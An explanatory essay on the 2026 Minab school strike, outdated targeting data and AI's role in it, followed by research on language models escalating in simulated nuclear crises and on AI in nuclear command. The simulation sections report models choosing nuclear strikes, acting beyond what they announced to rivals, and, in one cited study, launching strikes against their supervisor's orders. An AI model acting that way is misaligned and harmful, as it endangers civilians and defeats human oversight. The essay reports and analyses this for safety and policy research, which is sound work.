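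The Pentagon has not published its investigation. Satellite pictures, videos and witness accounts show what happened on the ground, but nearly everything known about the American side comes from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously.

### A school day in Minab

*As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, an Associated Press report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, gives a timeline of the morning. Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9.40. Teachers in Minab, about 1,000 kilometres away, decided to send the children home and started phoning parents. At 10.15 state media announced that schools across the country were closing. Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) describes a satellite image from 10.23 in which the school and the base are still intact.

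The exact time of the strike is uncertain. The provincial governor put it at about 10.45, according to *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), a Washington Post story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer. But a father told the Post that he arrived at about 11.20 and was waiting at the door for his sons, aged seven and eight, when the first missile hit. Both boys died. He gave the interview in the presence of a local media organisation with government ties, though the AP also found that the school had called parents to collect their children.

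A Reuters investigation published by The Business Standard, *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*, found signs of at least seven explosions along a line of about 325 metres through the school and the base next door. The AP could not establish how many weapons hit the school itself. Video shows a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the base, and the United States is the only country in the war that uses Tomahawks.

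Reported death tolls differ. The Post gave an early figure from Iranian state media, and an NPR story on Michigan Public (2026) gave a lower one. Cohen's CNN story, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, gives a later state media figure. The newsletter writer Shalev (2026), in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*, quotes Minab's prosecutor on the toll. The AP reports a count by the British group Airwars.

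| Who counted | Dead | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian state media, March | At least 175 | "Many" |
| NPR, March | At least 165 | "Many" |
| Iranian state media, as CNN reported it in July | 182 | 168 |
| Minab's prosecutor | 156 | 120 |
| Airwars | 157 to 168 | At least 123 |

Airwars identified 157 victims by name, which is the most reliable minimum. They include 26 members of the school's staff and five parents, each of whom also lost a child. The number 168 is harder to interpret because the AP reports it as state media's total, while CNN reports it as state media's count of the children alone.

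### How the building stayed on the target list

By the time of the strike, the school had been separate from the base for about ten years. The New York Times (2026) found from satellite images that a fence went up between 2013 and 2016. The watchtowers near the building disappeared, three public entrances opened, and a sports field appeared on the asphalt. The walls were painted blue and pink. The school had a website with years of posts, and a satellite image from December 2025 shows people standing in front of the building.

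The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) keeps a database of thousands of possible targets, and each entry has an office responsible for updating it. One of the Post's sources thought the office responsible for this building was either the DIA or Central Command's own intelligence staff. The DIA had paid more attention to China, North Korea and Iran's missiles than to Iran's navy. A former defence official quoted in Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike* said that after analysts add a building to the database, nobody may look at it again until planners consider striking it.

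Errors accumulate under such a system even if nobody is careless. If a hypothetical 1% of buildings changed use each year, about 96 of every 1,000 entries would be wrong after ten years. An old list therefore needs a fresh check before anyone uses it.

An American analyst noticed the change in Minab in 2019. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report, the analyst recorded it in a digital tool with no link to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected the entry. The main database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual data entry. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years late. An unnamed official gave the AP a similar account and added that the people who prepared targets did not know the building was a school.

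In July, CNN reported another missed chance. According to a Chinese-language summary by Yuan (2026) for the news agency Xinhua, CNN found that both MIDB and MARS carried warnings that the information on Iranian targets needed updating before use. Three anonymous sources said that senior commanders had bypassed the warnings, and two of the sources gave "expediency" as the reason. Pentagon leaders were pressing junior officers for targets, so analysts first updated the files on missile launchers, aircraft and other mobile targets that most threatened American forces.

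That order of work makes sense because a launcher may fire or drive away within the hour. But it left fixed buildings until last, and their files were more likely to be very old. The buildings in Minab would still have been there the next day, so commanders could have postponed that strike until analysts had checked the file. Waiting might have given the base's staff time to leave after the first bombs fell, but missing them would have mattered far less than bombing a school full of children.

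The reported warnings probably did not single out the school. If a notice appears on most of a thousand entries, a commander can infer that some are likely to be wrong but not which ones. The commander can then hold back all the flagged entries, have staff check them, or accept the risk. According to CNN, the commanders accepted the risk.

The building kept the wrong label through the remaining steps. According to the New York Times, the DIA's coding marked it as a military target, and officers at Central Command used the outdated data to produce the coordinates. One of the Post's sources said the file listed it as a factory. Lawyers normally review such targets, and a three-star commander or someone more senior approves them, but nobody has publicly identified who approved this one. American doctrine also includes "target vetting", a check on the intelligence behind a target, but commanders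 may skip it. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. It is unclear whether Central Command skipped it for this strike.

The no-strike list should have been a separate safeguard. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had sharply cut the Pentagon office updating these lists, and a former official told the AP that the bombing was a natural result of such changes. But Wes Bryant, who used to work in that office, said people at the Pentagon already knew the list was out of date while he was there. The cuts therefore did not cause the problem, though they stopped work that might have fixed it.

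### How much AI had to do with it

In March the journalist Reed Albergotti blamed people for the strike in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), citing former military officials and unnamed people familiar with parts of the campaign. They said the base was a "deliberate" target, the kind analysts choose long in advance, while the military uses AI mostly to identify unknown or moving targets. People would normally check such a target again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they noticed anything odd, they could have software compare old and new images pixel by pixel, but Albergotti's sources did not know whether anyone had asked for that.

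Officials told the New York Times that a common human error was the likely cause, and earlier strikes make this plausible. In 1999 the CIA used outdated maps to locate a Yugoslav arms agency and mistakenly picked the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Military planners assumed that the CIA had checked the site, and the strike killed three people. In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (2026), the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof compares Minab with two American strikes in Afghanistan, one that hit a medical facility in 2015 and one that killed ten civilians in 2021.

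In September Bloomberg reported a larger role for AI. According to *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026), Bloomberg's sources were officials familiar with the unreleased Pentagon investigation. They said the investigation had identified failures including outdated intelligence, a wrong classification, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, which fits the Post's account of Maven's part in preparing the target list.

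Less than three weeks after the strike, Albergotti concluded that the speculation about AI had "turned out to be wrong." That now looks premature, because Bloomberg's sources were describing the findings of an inquiry. But nobody can check what investigators meant by heavy reliance until the Pentagon publishes their report. They may have meant that reviewers trusted Maven's list too much, or only that the software produced targets faster than people could review them.

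David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said on 23 October that he believed a human had made the final decision and that AI had helped with targeting (EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026). This is an informed opinion about how such strikes normally work, and it matches Admiral Cooper's assurance in March that humans always make the final decisions.

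All three accounts could be true. Maven could have recommended the building because the database called it military, and an officer could have approved it for the same reason. The disagreement is over whether a slower campaign would have caught the error. It might not have, since staff failed to correct the entry during several earlier reviews. But CNN's sources say analysts ran out of time to update the less urgent files, and with fewer targets they would have updated more of them. The pace probably made the strike more likely, but the pressure for speed came from Pentagon leaders as well as from the software.

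Albergotti argues that AI probably would not have made this mistake, because it can compare pictures and search the internet much faster than an analyst. That is plausible, but AI would have helped only if someone had connected it to those sources and told it to check them. The Los Angeles Times found at least two intelligence databases that have never been connected to the official target database.

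If they followed normal practice, the people who reviewed the Minab target had a day or more for the final check, unlike the Patriot crews of 2003, and the commander could have refused the strike. But they apparently lacked a crucial fact that an American analyst had recorded seven years earlier. Because the children's presence could not change the decision, the strike failed the tracking condition for meaningful human control. This conclusion rests on anonymous accounts, and the full report may yet show that somebody saw a recent picture and misread it.

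### Lavender and the twenty-second check

Reports about the Israeli army describe a much shorter review. In April 2024 the magazine +972 and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, a program used in Gaza. The officers said Lavender rated how likely residents were to be militants and marked as many as 37,000 people in the first weeks of the war. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to make sure the person was a man. According to the officers, the army knew that about 10% of Lavender's identifications were wrong.

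The army denied using an AI system to identify terrorists. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently. It has not released records that would settle the matter. The two accounts may not conflict entirely, because an army can require independent checks while tired officers spend 20 seconds on each.

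At 20 seconds each, one person could review 37,000 names in about five working weeks. Suppose Lavender marks 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly, and ten of those 100 are women. Checking only whether each target is a man would catch those ten mistakes and miss the other 90. Officers who spent 20 minutes on the same check would still catch only ten. To catch the rest, they would need separate evidence about what each man had done, and time to read it. The reviewers in Minab seem to have had enough time but lacked separate evidence about the target.

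### The duty to verify

The law of war allows for honest mistakes, but it requires attackers to try to avoid them. According to Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026), an attacking force must do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective, and must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not one. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, sets out these duties. The United States never ratified the protocol, but Human Rights Watch treats the duties as customary law, which binds even states that have not ratified the treaty.

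Governments generally take "feasible" to mean practically possible in the circumstances. The crew of the Vincennes had seven minutes, so they could do little more than read their screens. The planners of Epic Fury were targeting a fixed building on a date their own side had chosen. Recent satellite pictures existed, and an internet search would have found the school, so it is hard to argue that verifying the target was infeasible.

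A force that cannot check a building can leave it off the first day's list. On that view, a shortage of analysts limits how many targets a force may strike but does not lower the standard for each one. This would hold even if, as a commander might argue, no staff could check thousands of old entries in the last weeks before a war.

Violating the duty to verify is not automatically a crime, but Human Rights Watch says that a serious violation is a war crime if a person commits it deliberately or recklessly. Broadly, an officer is reckless if he or she sees a danger and goes ahead anyway, and negligent if he or she fails to notice a danger that should have been noticed. The reported warnings matter because the case for recklessness is much stronger if commanders knew that the files needed checking and approved the targets anyway than if the system gave no warning.

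In a report dated 14 September, the United Nations' fact-finding mission on Iran found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack in the Minab strike. *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026) quotes the mission as describing the failure to identify the school as "beyond mere negligence" and the American state of mind as recklessness. The mission reached the same legal conclusion about a strike on a sports hall in Lamerd that killed 22 people. The United States denies carrying out the Lamerd strike.

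Anzalone also reports the mission's finding that the United States intentionally targeted the school building, meaning that the missile was aimed at that building, not at the base next door. This does not imply that the attackers knew children were inside. The mission's finding of recklessness would make little sense if it thought they knew.

"Reasonable grounds" is also a much lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. According to Shalev, the mission worked without American help because Washington did not answer any of its three letters. But the mission is hard to dismiss as biased toward Tehran. Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026) reports that it also accused Iran's government of crimes against humanity against its own people.

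### The inquiry, Congress and the proposed cure

The last step of the kill chain, assessing the strike, gives a force its best chance to learn from a mistake. According to Cohen's sources, staff finished the first two stages of the damage assessment within a week and found that the United States was responsible. By early July nobody had ordered the third stage, in which DIA analysts usually review all the relevant pictures and intelligence. Central Command had also given only a handful of officers access to the investigators' interviews, although other commanders were still bombing Iran and could have used the lessons.

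A US official told Cohen that a separate investigation by a general from outside Central Command had replaced the third stage. The findings reached Central Command in April, and the official said the command needed more time because the failures went back years. The inquiry was still unpublished in late October. The Pentagon had accepted responsibility within a month of the 2021 strike in Afghanistan that killed ten civilians.

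President Trump first blamed Iran and later said "I don't think it was us." Admiral Cooper came closest to an official admission on 19 May. According to Shalev, he conceded that the Pentagon's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. Anzalone describes a narrower admission, which linked the strike to American attacks on nearby military sites.

The silence also matters for deterrence, because a government that does not know whether a strike was a mistake may assume it was deliberate policy. Many people in China never accepted that the 1999 embassy bombing was an accident. Iran's government used the deaths in Minab politically, and its negotiators in talks with the United States called their team "Minab 168". No public evidence shows that the strike changed Iran's military decisions, but it gave the government a cause that many Iranians could share.

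Members of both parties in Congress have asked for the full findings. Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, told Cooper in May that the military used to acknowledge such mistakes quickly, Common Dreams reports. At a hearing on 16 September, witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Minab supports their warning, because a law requiring a person's signature would have changed nothing there. A rule requiring the approving officer to see the date of the latest picture might have made a difference.

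The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that Central Command has tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. Some targeting specialists who spoke to the Los Angeles Times had suggested a similar check, in which software would compare each target with public services such as Google Maps and send anything suspicious to a person.

Such a check could save a lot of work. Suppose a list of 2,000 targets includes ten that are really schools or clinics. Software that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 5% of the other 1,990 would send analysts about 109 entries. Ten analysts spending half an hour on each entry could review these in under six hours, whereas the whole list would take them 100 hours. One school or clinic would remain among the 1,891 entries the software passed, and reviewers might look at those less carefully than before.

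The check works only if the software uses evidence that did not come from the target database. An opponent could still mark a barracks as a school on a public map, so analysts would have to look at recent pictures. The check also needs people with the skill and time to deal with what the software flags. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first ran Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career over two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to fill the jobs.

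## Language models in simulated crises

The software in the Minab case dealt with places and objects. Language models can also answer broader questions, such as how a government should respond to a blockade, and military staffs have begun to use them for this kind of planning. Researchers study the advice they give by putting them in charge of a country in a simulated crisis, or making them its leader's adviser, and recording how far they escalate.

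### How the experiments work

Researchers write a prompt describing the country, its rival, the dispute and a list of permitted actions. The model writes out its reasoning and picks an action. In longer experiments, a program or a second model works out the consequences, adds them to the next prompt and starts the next turn. A model's output is partly random, and the same prompt can lead to peace talks in one run and an air strike in the next, so researchers usually run each game several times.

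Several of the lists build on the work of the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn, who arranged the steps towards all-out nuclear war on a 44-rung ladder in 1965. To compare games, researchers give each step a score. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) scored de-escalating steps at −2, ordinary steps at 0, posturing at 4, non-violent escalation at 12, violent escalation at 28 and a nuclear strike at 60. A country that takes one de-escalating step, one act of posturing and one non-violent escalation in a day scores 14.

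The scoring weights are a matter of judgment. Fifteen acts of posturing score the same as one nuclear strike, so readers need the study's count of the worst actions as well as its average score.

### Two early studies

Rivera and colleagues had eight copies of one model play eight countries for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 and GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm. The games began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no conflict. Every model escalated at first, even in the games that began without conflict, and none de-escalated significantly later. GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose from 10 to 26 in the games that began peacefully. GPT-4-Base used nuclear weapons in about 7% of its actions, once giving the reason "We have it! Let's use it." GPT-3.5 and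 Llama 2 used them in about 0.2% of their actions, and GPT-4 and Claude 2 never did.

In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) put 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, through a simulated crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan, then gave the same game to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Players set the rules for a new AI weapon, then responded after it misfired and caused Chinese casualties. Of the 21 possible actions, none of them nuclear, GPT-3.5 chose 16 about as often as the experts did. The figure was 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. The models also simulated the discussion within each team, but the simulated advisers hardly ever disagreed. When the researchers described every adviser as a strict pacifist or an aggressive sociopath, the models' choices did not change significantly. A commander who used such a model to rehearse a debate among advisers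 would have learned little from it.

### Payne's nuclear games

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran longer contests between newer models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games, totalling 329 turns, as the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played each of the others six times and itself once.

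On every turn, a model first assessed the situation and forecast its rival's next move. It then announced an intended action and separately chose its actual one. It had 30 options, from surrender to destroying the rival's cities, described in words without numbers. Both sides moved at once, and each saw the other's announcement and action only on the next turn. An announcement therefore could not warn the rival of that turn's move, but it could build or damage the model's reputation for honesty.

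GPT-5.2 did roughly what it had announced 75% of the time, Claude 72% and Gemini 50%. Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time at low levels of escalation, but went further than announced 70% of the time at middle levels, where nuclear threats begin. Its rivals could see this record but failed to adapt to it.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Reached the level of a tactical nuclear strike | Reached the level of a threat to cities | Chose all-out nuclear war |
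|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% | 64% | Never |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% | 36% | Never |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% | 29% | Once |

The wins leave out the games a model played against itself, while the percentages include them.

News reports focused on another of Payne's figures, that 95% of the games included the use of tactical nuclear weapons. But this figure counts every game in which either side reached, even once, the rung for a tactical strike or a higher one, and two of the higher rungs are threats against cities rather than strikes. The LessWrong essay *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* points out that no model chose options at or above a tactical strike in more than 11% of its actions.

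The essay's main criticism concerns accidents in the simulation. Once a side reached the nuclear rungs, each of its moves had a 5% to 15% chance of an accident, which always pushed the move one to three rungs higher. This happened 46 times and caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars, both after GPT-5.2 had chosen a less severe move. Payne acknowledges this, although some of the paper's notes say that GPT-5.2 "chose" strategic nuclear war. Accidents are reasonable to simulate, since real orders go astray, but real accidents can also weaken or stop an attack.

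Even after these corrections, the models were much readier to use nuclear weapons than governments have been since 1945. Only GPT-5.2's game against itself stayed below the level of a tactical strike, and it ran for 40 turns without a decisive victory.

### What a deadline did

GPT-5.2's behavior changed most when games had a deadline. It typically escalated as far as the forward deployment of tactical nuclear weapons in games without a deadline, but as far as a threat to destroy cities, or the final warning before destroying them, in games with one. It reached the level of a tactical strike in one of the six games without a deadline and in all eight with one.

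In a game over mineral rights, the side holding more territory after turn 15 would win everything. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn. It wrote that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat", then chose a limited nuclear strike and won. In another game, it showed restraint for 18 turns and then ordered several tactical strikes, "strictly limited to military targets", which the game's accident rule turned into an attack on cities.

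The pattern is unlikely to be luck. If deadlines had made no difference, there would have been only about a 3% chance of all six of GPT-5.2's wins falling in the deadline games. But Payne used different stories for the two kinds of game, and some of the deadline stories pushed players towards nuclear weapons. In one, players read that survival required "decisive nuclear action", and in another that "all options must be considered". The story about mineral rights contained no such hint, and GPT-5.2 reached the nuclear level there too, so the deadline probably had some effect of its own. A better test would use the same story with and without a deadline.

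This matters for safety testing. Someone who had seen only the open-ended games would have called GPT-5.2 the most cautious of the three models.

### Did the threats deter?

Nuclear threats usually failed in these games. After a move on the nuclear rungs, the rival de-escalated on the next turn 25% of the time. After a tactical strike or anything higher, it did so 18% of the time by one of Payne's counts and 14% by another. When one side explicitly said what it would do if the other took a certain step, the rival de-escalated after 77 of 285 such threats (27%).

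To judge whether the threats helped, we would need to know how often rivals de-escalated without being threatened. If they did so 10% of the time, a rate of 27% after a threat would be a considerable success, but if they did so 40% of the time, the threats made matters worse.

The rules also discouraged retreat. The side that chose the more escalatory action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game, however many people had died. None of the models used the eight options for making concessions, even the symbolic one. Payne suggests that training may have made surrender harder for a model to choose than escalation, or that the models treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation. A simpler explanation is that conceding was usually a bad move in this game. Real governments face different incentives, because giving up an island to avoid a nuclear war is not necessarily a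 defeat.

The games illustrate why a deterrent needs more than weapons. GPT-5.2 had the stronger nuclear force in some of the open-ended games it lost. Its rivals predicted restraint and kept taking territory. In Schelling's terms, they treated its promise not to fire as credible, but not its threat to fire if they crossed a line. Credible threats did not guarantee peace either. When Claude played itself, each side rated the other's threats as highly believable, but the game reached nuclear use by turn 4 and ended in seven turns.

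### The same question, different answers

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked language models single questions instead of having them play a game. CSIS and the data company Scale AI published the study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, in August. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about escalation and 25 each about arms control, building nuclear weapons, and stopping another country from building them. The researchers varied which country made the decision, added sentences to some versions, and asked eight models each question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers.

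The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick and four Chinese models (DeepSeek-V3.2, ERNIE 4.5, GLM-4.7 and Qwen3). In the escalation scenarios, they could recommend not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force. The share of answers that recommended either nuclear option ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, and nearly all of these were threats. Each model recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of its answers, and Claude never did.

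A model's answers on one subject poorly predicted its answers on others. Claude was among the least forceful in a crisis but refused arms-control agreements more often than five of the other seven models. All eight almost always advised against building nuclear weapons.

The models also gave inconsistent answers. All five of a model's answers to the same escalation question matched in only 43% of cases, and in 24% they included both nuclear and non-nuclear recommendations. DeepSeek mixed the two in 42% of cases and Gemini in 13%. If a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five on some question, and five staff officers ask it separately, there is a 67% chance that at least one of them receives that recommendation. An officer who sees only one answer cannot tell how often the model would give it.

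Consistency is not the same as caution, however. Gemini gave the steadiest answers and also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of cases.

The country in the scenario made a large difference. Averaged across the models, nuclear options made up 31% of the answers when the decision-maker was North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and about 10% for the United States, in otherwise identical situations. Some of this difference may be justified, because countries have different nuclear doctrines. A quarter of the sampled answers for China mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. But a staff that used a model to forecast a rival's next move would also inherit any prejudice behind the gap, and might overestimate the risk of a first strike.

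Changes in wording had smaller effects in this study. Some versions added that the country's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was a possible response. This raised the share of nuclear options by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about four for GPT-5.2 and GLM. The share did not change significantly for the other five models.

Wording mattered much more in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026). The model advised a nuclear-armed country whose rival could not strike back. Launching won the game at once, and the prompt did not mention civilians and said that the leaders expected to win. In the mildest version, the country was certain to win without launching. GPT-5.2 still recommended a launch in every English run, while Claude Opus 4.6 never did. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended one in 40% of English runs and in no Japanese runs.

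The language Sonnet reasoned in affected its launch rate more than the language of the question did. With an English prompt, adding an instruction to write all its analysis in English raised the launch rate from 40% to 93%. When the instruction was to write the analysis in Japanese instead, the rate was 37%. A user could easily add an instruction like the English one without expecting it to affect the recommendation.

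All three of the 2026 studies tested GPT-5.2, with very different results. It recommended launching in at least 93% of runs in every scenario and language Touchent tested, never chose all-out nuclear war in Payne's games, and recommended nuclear use in under 2% of its answers to escalation questions in Jensen and colleagues' study. A model's rate of nuclear use therefore means little without the rules and instructions it was tested under.

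### Can users make a model more cautious?

Instructions can make a model calmer as well as more aggressive. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) reran the peaceful version of Rivera's game with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. They tried changes that a user without technical knowledge could make. One lowered the "temperature", a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses words. The others added fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800.

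| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1) | 6.37 | – |
| Add a short summary of research on escalation | About 5.9 | 8% |
| Ask the model to balance its goals against the risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Lower the temperature to 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Lower the temperature to 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Ask the model to consider ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

The eight countries took about six nuclear actions in ten games without any changes, and none when the prompt asked for ways to de-escalate. The games with that prompt still grew tenser over the 14 days, but their score on the last day was about 40% lower than in the unchanged games. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security work are premature.

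That conclusion goes further than one small model can support, as they partly concede in their list of limitations. They reasonably chose Mistral-7B because they expected a model with so little safety training to be hard to restrain, but a larger model might respond differently to the same words. They also did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims. The advice with the lowest escalation score is not always the best for deterrence, because a model told to look for ways to de-escalate may give in and lose, as GPT-5.2 did in Payne's open-ended games.

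Lowering the temperature makes answers more repeatable but not better. It may also hide the disagreement between runs that would have warned a user not to rely on any single answer. The added instructions take little effort and are worth using, but they help only if users remember to include them. Other wording in the prompt can also affect the answers, such as when an officer in a hurry types that the country must win by midnight.

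### Do the results matter outside the laboratory?

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that games between models produce evidence about models, not about how people would behave in a nuclear crisis. People come to a wargame with professional habits and attitudes to risk, and the organisers can ask them afterwards why they acted as they did. This is a strong argument against using games between models to predict a war, but a weaker one against using them to judge a model's advice, because a model has nothing to lose in either a simulated crisis or a real one.

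The models may also have been imitating characters they had learned about from books. Payne's briefings described one leader as young, charismatic and educated at Harvard, and the other as an unpredictable party boss of humble origins. Readers of Cold War history would recognise Kennedy and Khrushchev. When Gemini wrote that its reputation for unpredictability was a tool, it was partly repeating its brief. But each model played both leaders, and the three behaved very differently with the same instructions, so the briefs cannot fully explain their behaviour.

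Panda and Reddie think the texts used to train the models favour escalation. The classics of nuclear strategy mostly discuss threats and resolve, and governments exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on being believed. Far fewer authors have written about how to accept a defeat or end a nuclear war after the first few strikes. If a model recommends escalation because it is imitating these texts, the user still receives that advice. Fiction might instead encourage restraint. Touchent suggests that Japanese films and comics about nuclear destruction may help explain why some models are more restrained in Japanese. This is a guess, since nobody outside the companies can inspect the training data.

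The prompts steer the results, but real users will also write prompts that give a model their country's goals, a deadline and perhaps an instruction to find a way to win. If small changes in wording can alter the recommendation, that makes any single laboratory figure unreliable, but it is also a reason to worry about using models as advisers.

Payne accepts the objection that no government lets a model decide, telling Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) that "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos". But Payne added that models already advise human strategists and will do so more as they improve. Rivera and colleagues warned that people with too much information to absorb may come to follow a model's suggestions with little thought. In Horowitz and Kahn's aircraft test, some people with only seconds to decide changed their answers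 on an AI's advice.

A short deadline gives people less time to check a model's advice and, if GPT-5.2's behaviour is typical, may also make that advice more aggressive. None of these experiments tested the two effects together, because none had a person receive a model's recommendation and then decide. A direct test would give teams of experts the same crisis, with or without a model's advice, and either ten minutes or two hours to decide.

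Researchers would also have to repeat the tests on newer models. By December 2026 the leading public models were Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4, all more capable than any model in these studies. More capable models are not reliably more restrained. GPT-4 was more restrained than GPT-3.5 in 2024, but *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a 2025 study of 12 later models in which better reasoning did not reduce catastrophic behaviour. Some of those models launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders. The Pentagon's 30-day rule for adopting new models leaves little time to look for such behaviour.

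Even a good test result would not prove that a model will avoid escalation. Fujimoto and Benz compare the problem with verifying the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Inspectors under that treaty could distinguish two outwardly identical Soviet missiles by measuring the neutrons from their warheads, but no comparable measurement yet exists for language models.

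## Nuclear launch: the promise to keep a human in the loop

The models in those games could order nuclear strikes themselves. In the United States only the president can order one, and the government has promised that a human will stay in the loop. But the president would rely on information that machines have collected and may soon interpret, and would have only minutes to act on it.

### The president's minutes

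A missile takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States from a Russian silo, and may take 15 minutes or less from a submarine near the coast. The 400 American land-based missiles are vulnerable to a large attack because Russia knows where their silos are. "Launch under attack" means firing these missiles after a warning but before the incoming warheads arrive.

Infrared satellites usually detect a missile's exhaust within about a minute. Crews at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian warning command, then have about three minutes to make a first judgment about whether the attack is real. If they think it may be real, the Pentagon's command centre sets up a conference call with the president, the head of Strategic Command and any advisers it can reach. Officers describe the attack and the options for responding. The president proves his or her identity with a code and chooses an option, and the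 command centre sends a short coded order to the launch crews. Nobody else has to approve the order, although officers may refuse it if it is illegal.

The official timings are secret, but public estimates suggest a rough budget.

| Minutes | Missiles from Russian silos | Missiles from a nearby submarine |
|---|---|---|
| Flight time | 30 | 15 |
| Detecting the launch | −1 | −1 |
| Assessing the warning | −3 | −3 |
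| Holding the conference and briefing the president | −6 | −6 |
| Sending the order and getting the missiles away | −8 | −8 |
| Left for the decision | 12 | −3 |

In the submarine case, the president would have to cut the briefing short to launch in time. Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs that a president might have six minutes to decide whether to "release Armageddon".

However, the deadline applies only to the missiles in silos. Several American submarines are always hidden at sea with enough warheads to devastate any country. The Department of Defense's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review accordingly said that the United States can launch under attack but does not rely on doing so. A president who waits may lose the silos but still be able to retaliate with the submarines.

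### Where AI could enter

AI could influence most of this process without playing any part in the launch order. Early-warning systems are already partly automatic, and *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes several possible additions. Software could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, or detect that a sensor's odd readings come from a fault. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing a program for the Space Force that used an object's speed, shape and altitude to filter out false missile tracks. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has announced plans for software that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and find connections that analysts might miss.

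Software could also draft the options the president hears, and protect or route the messages that carry the order. Fujimoto and Benz point out that the Pentagon's JADC2 plan for linking sensors and shooters also included nuclear command. That could give the president a fuller picture, but it could also make an enemy's attack on the network during a conventional war look like preparation for a nuclear strike.

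Some of these uses could make a mistaken launch less likely, since faulty equipment has caused several false alarms. But Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, warn that training data for nuclear command systems is scarce, and that a program that does well in simulations may perform poorly in real operations. There are no records of a large nuclear attack to train on. An opponent might also corrupt the training data so that the program misses certain threats, and the fault might go unnoticed until a crisis.

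A promise about the last step does not cover any of this. Suppose a program wrongly merges two sets of sensor readings and reports a 95% chance that an attack is under way. An officer passes the figure on, and a president with a few minutes left orders a launch. A human would have made the decision, but based on false information, as apparently happened in Minab. Unlike in Minab, there would have been no chance to check it.

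### The false alarm of September 1983

On the night of 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the Soviet satellite-warning centre south of Moscow. The system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. It rated the warning as highly reliable. Relations were very tense because Soviet fighters had shot down a South Korean airliner three weeks earlier, killing 269 people.

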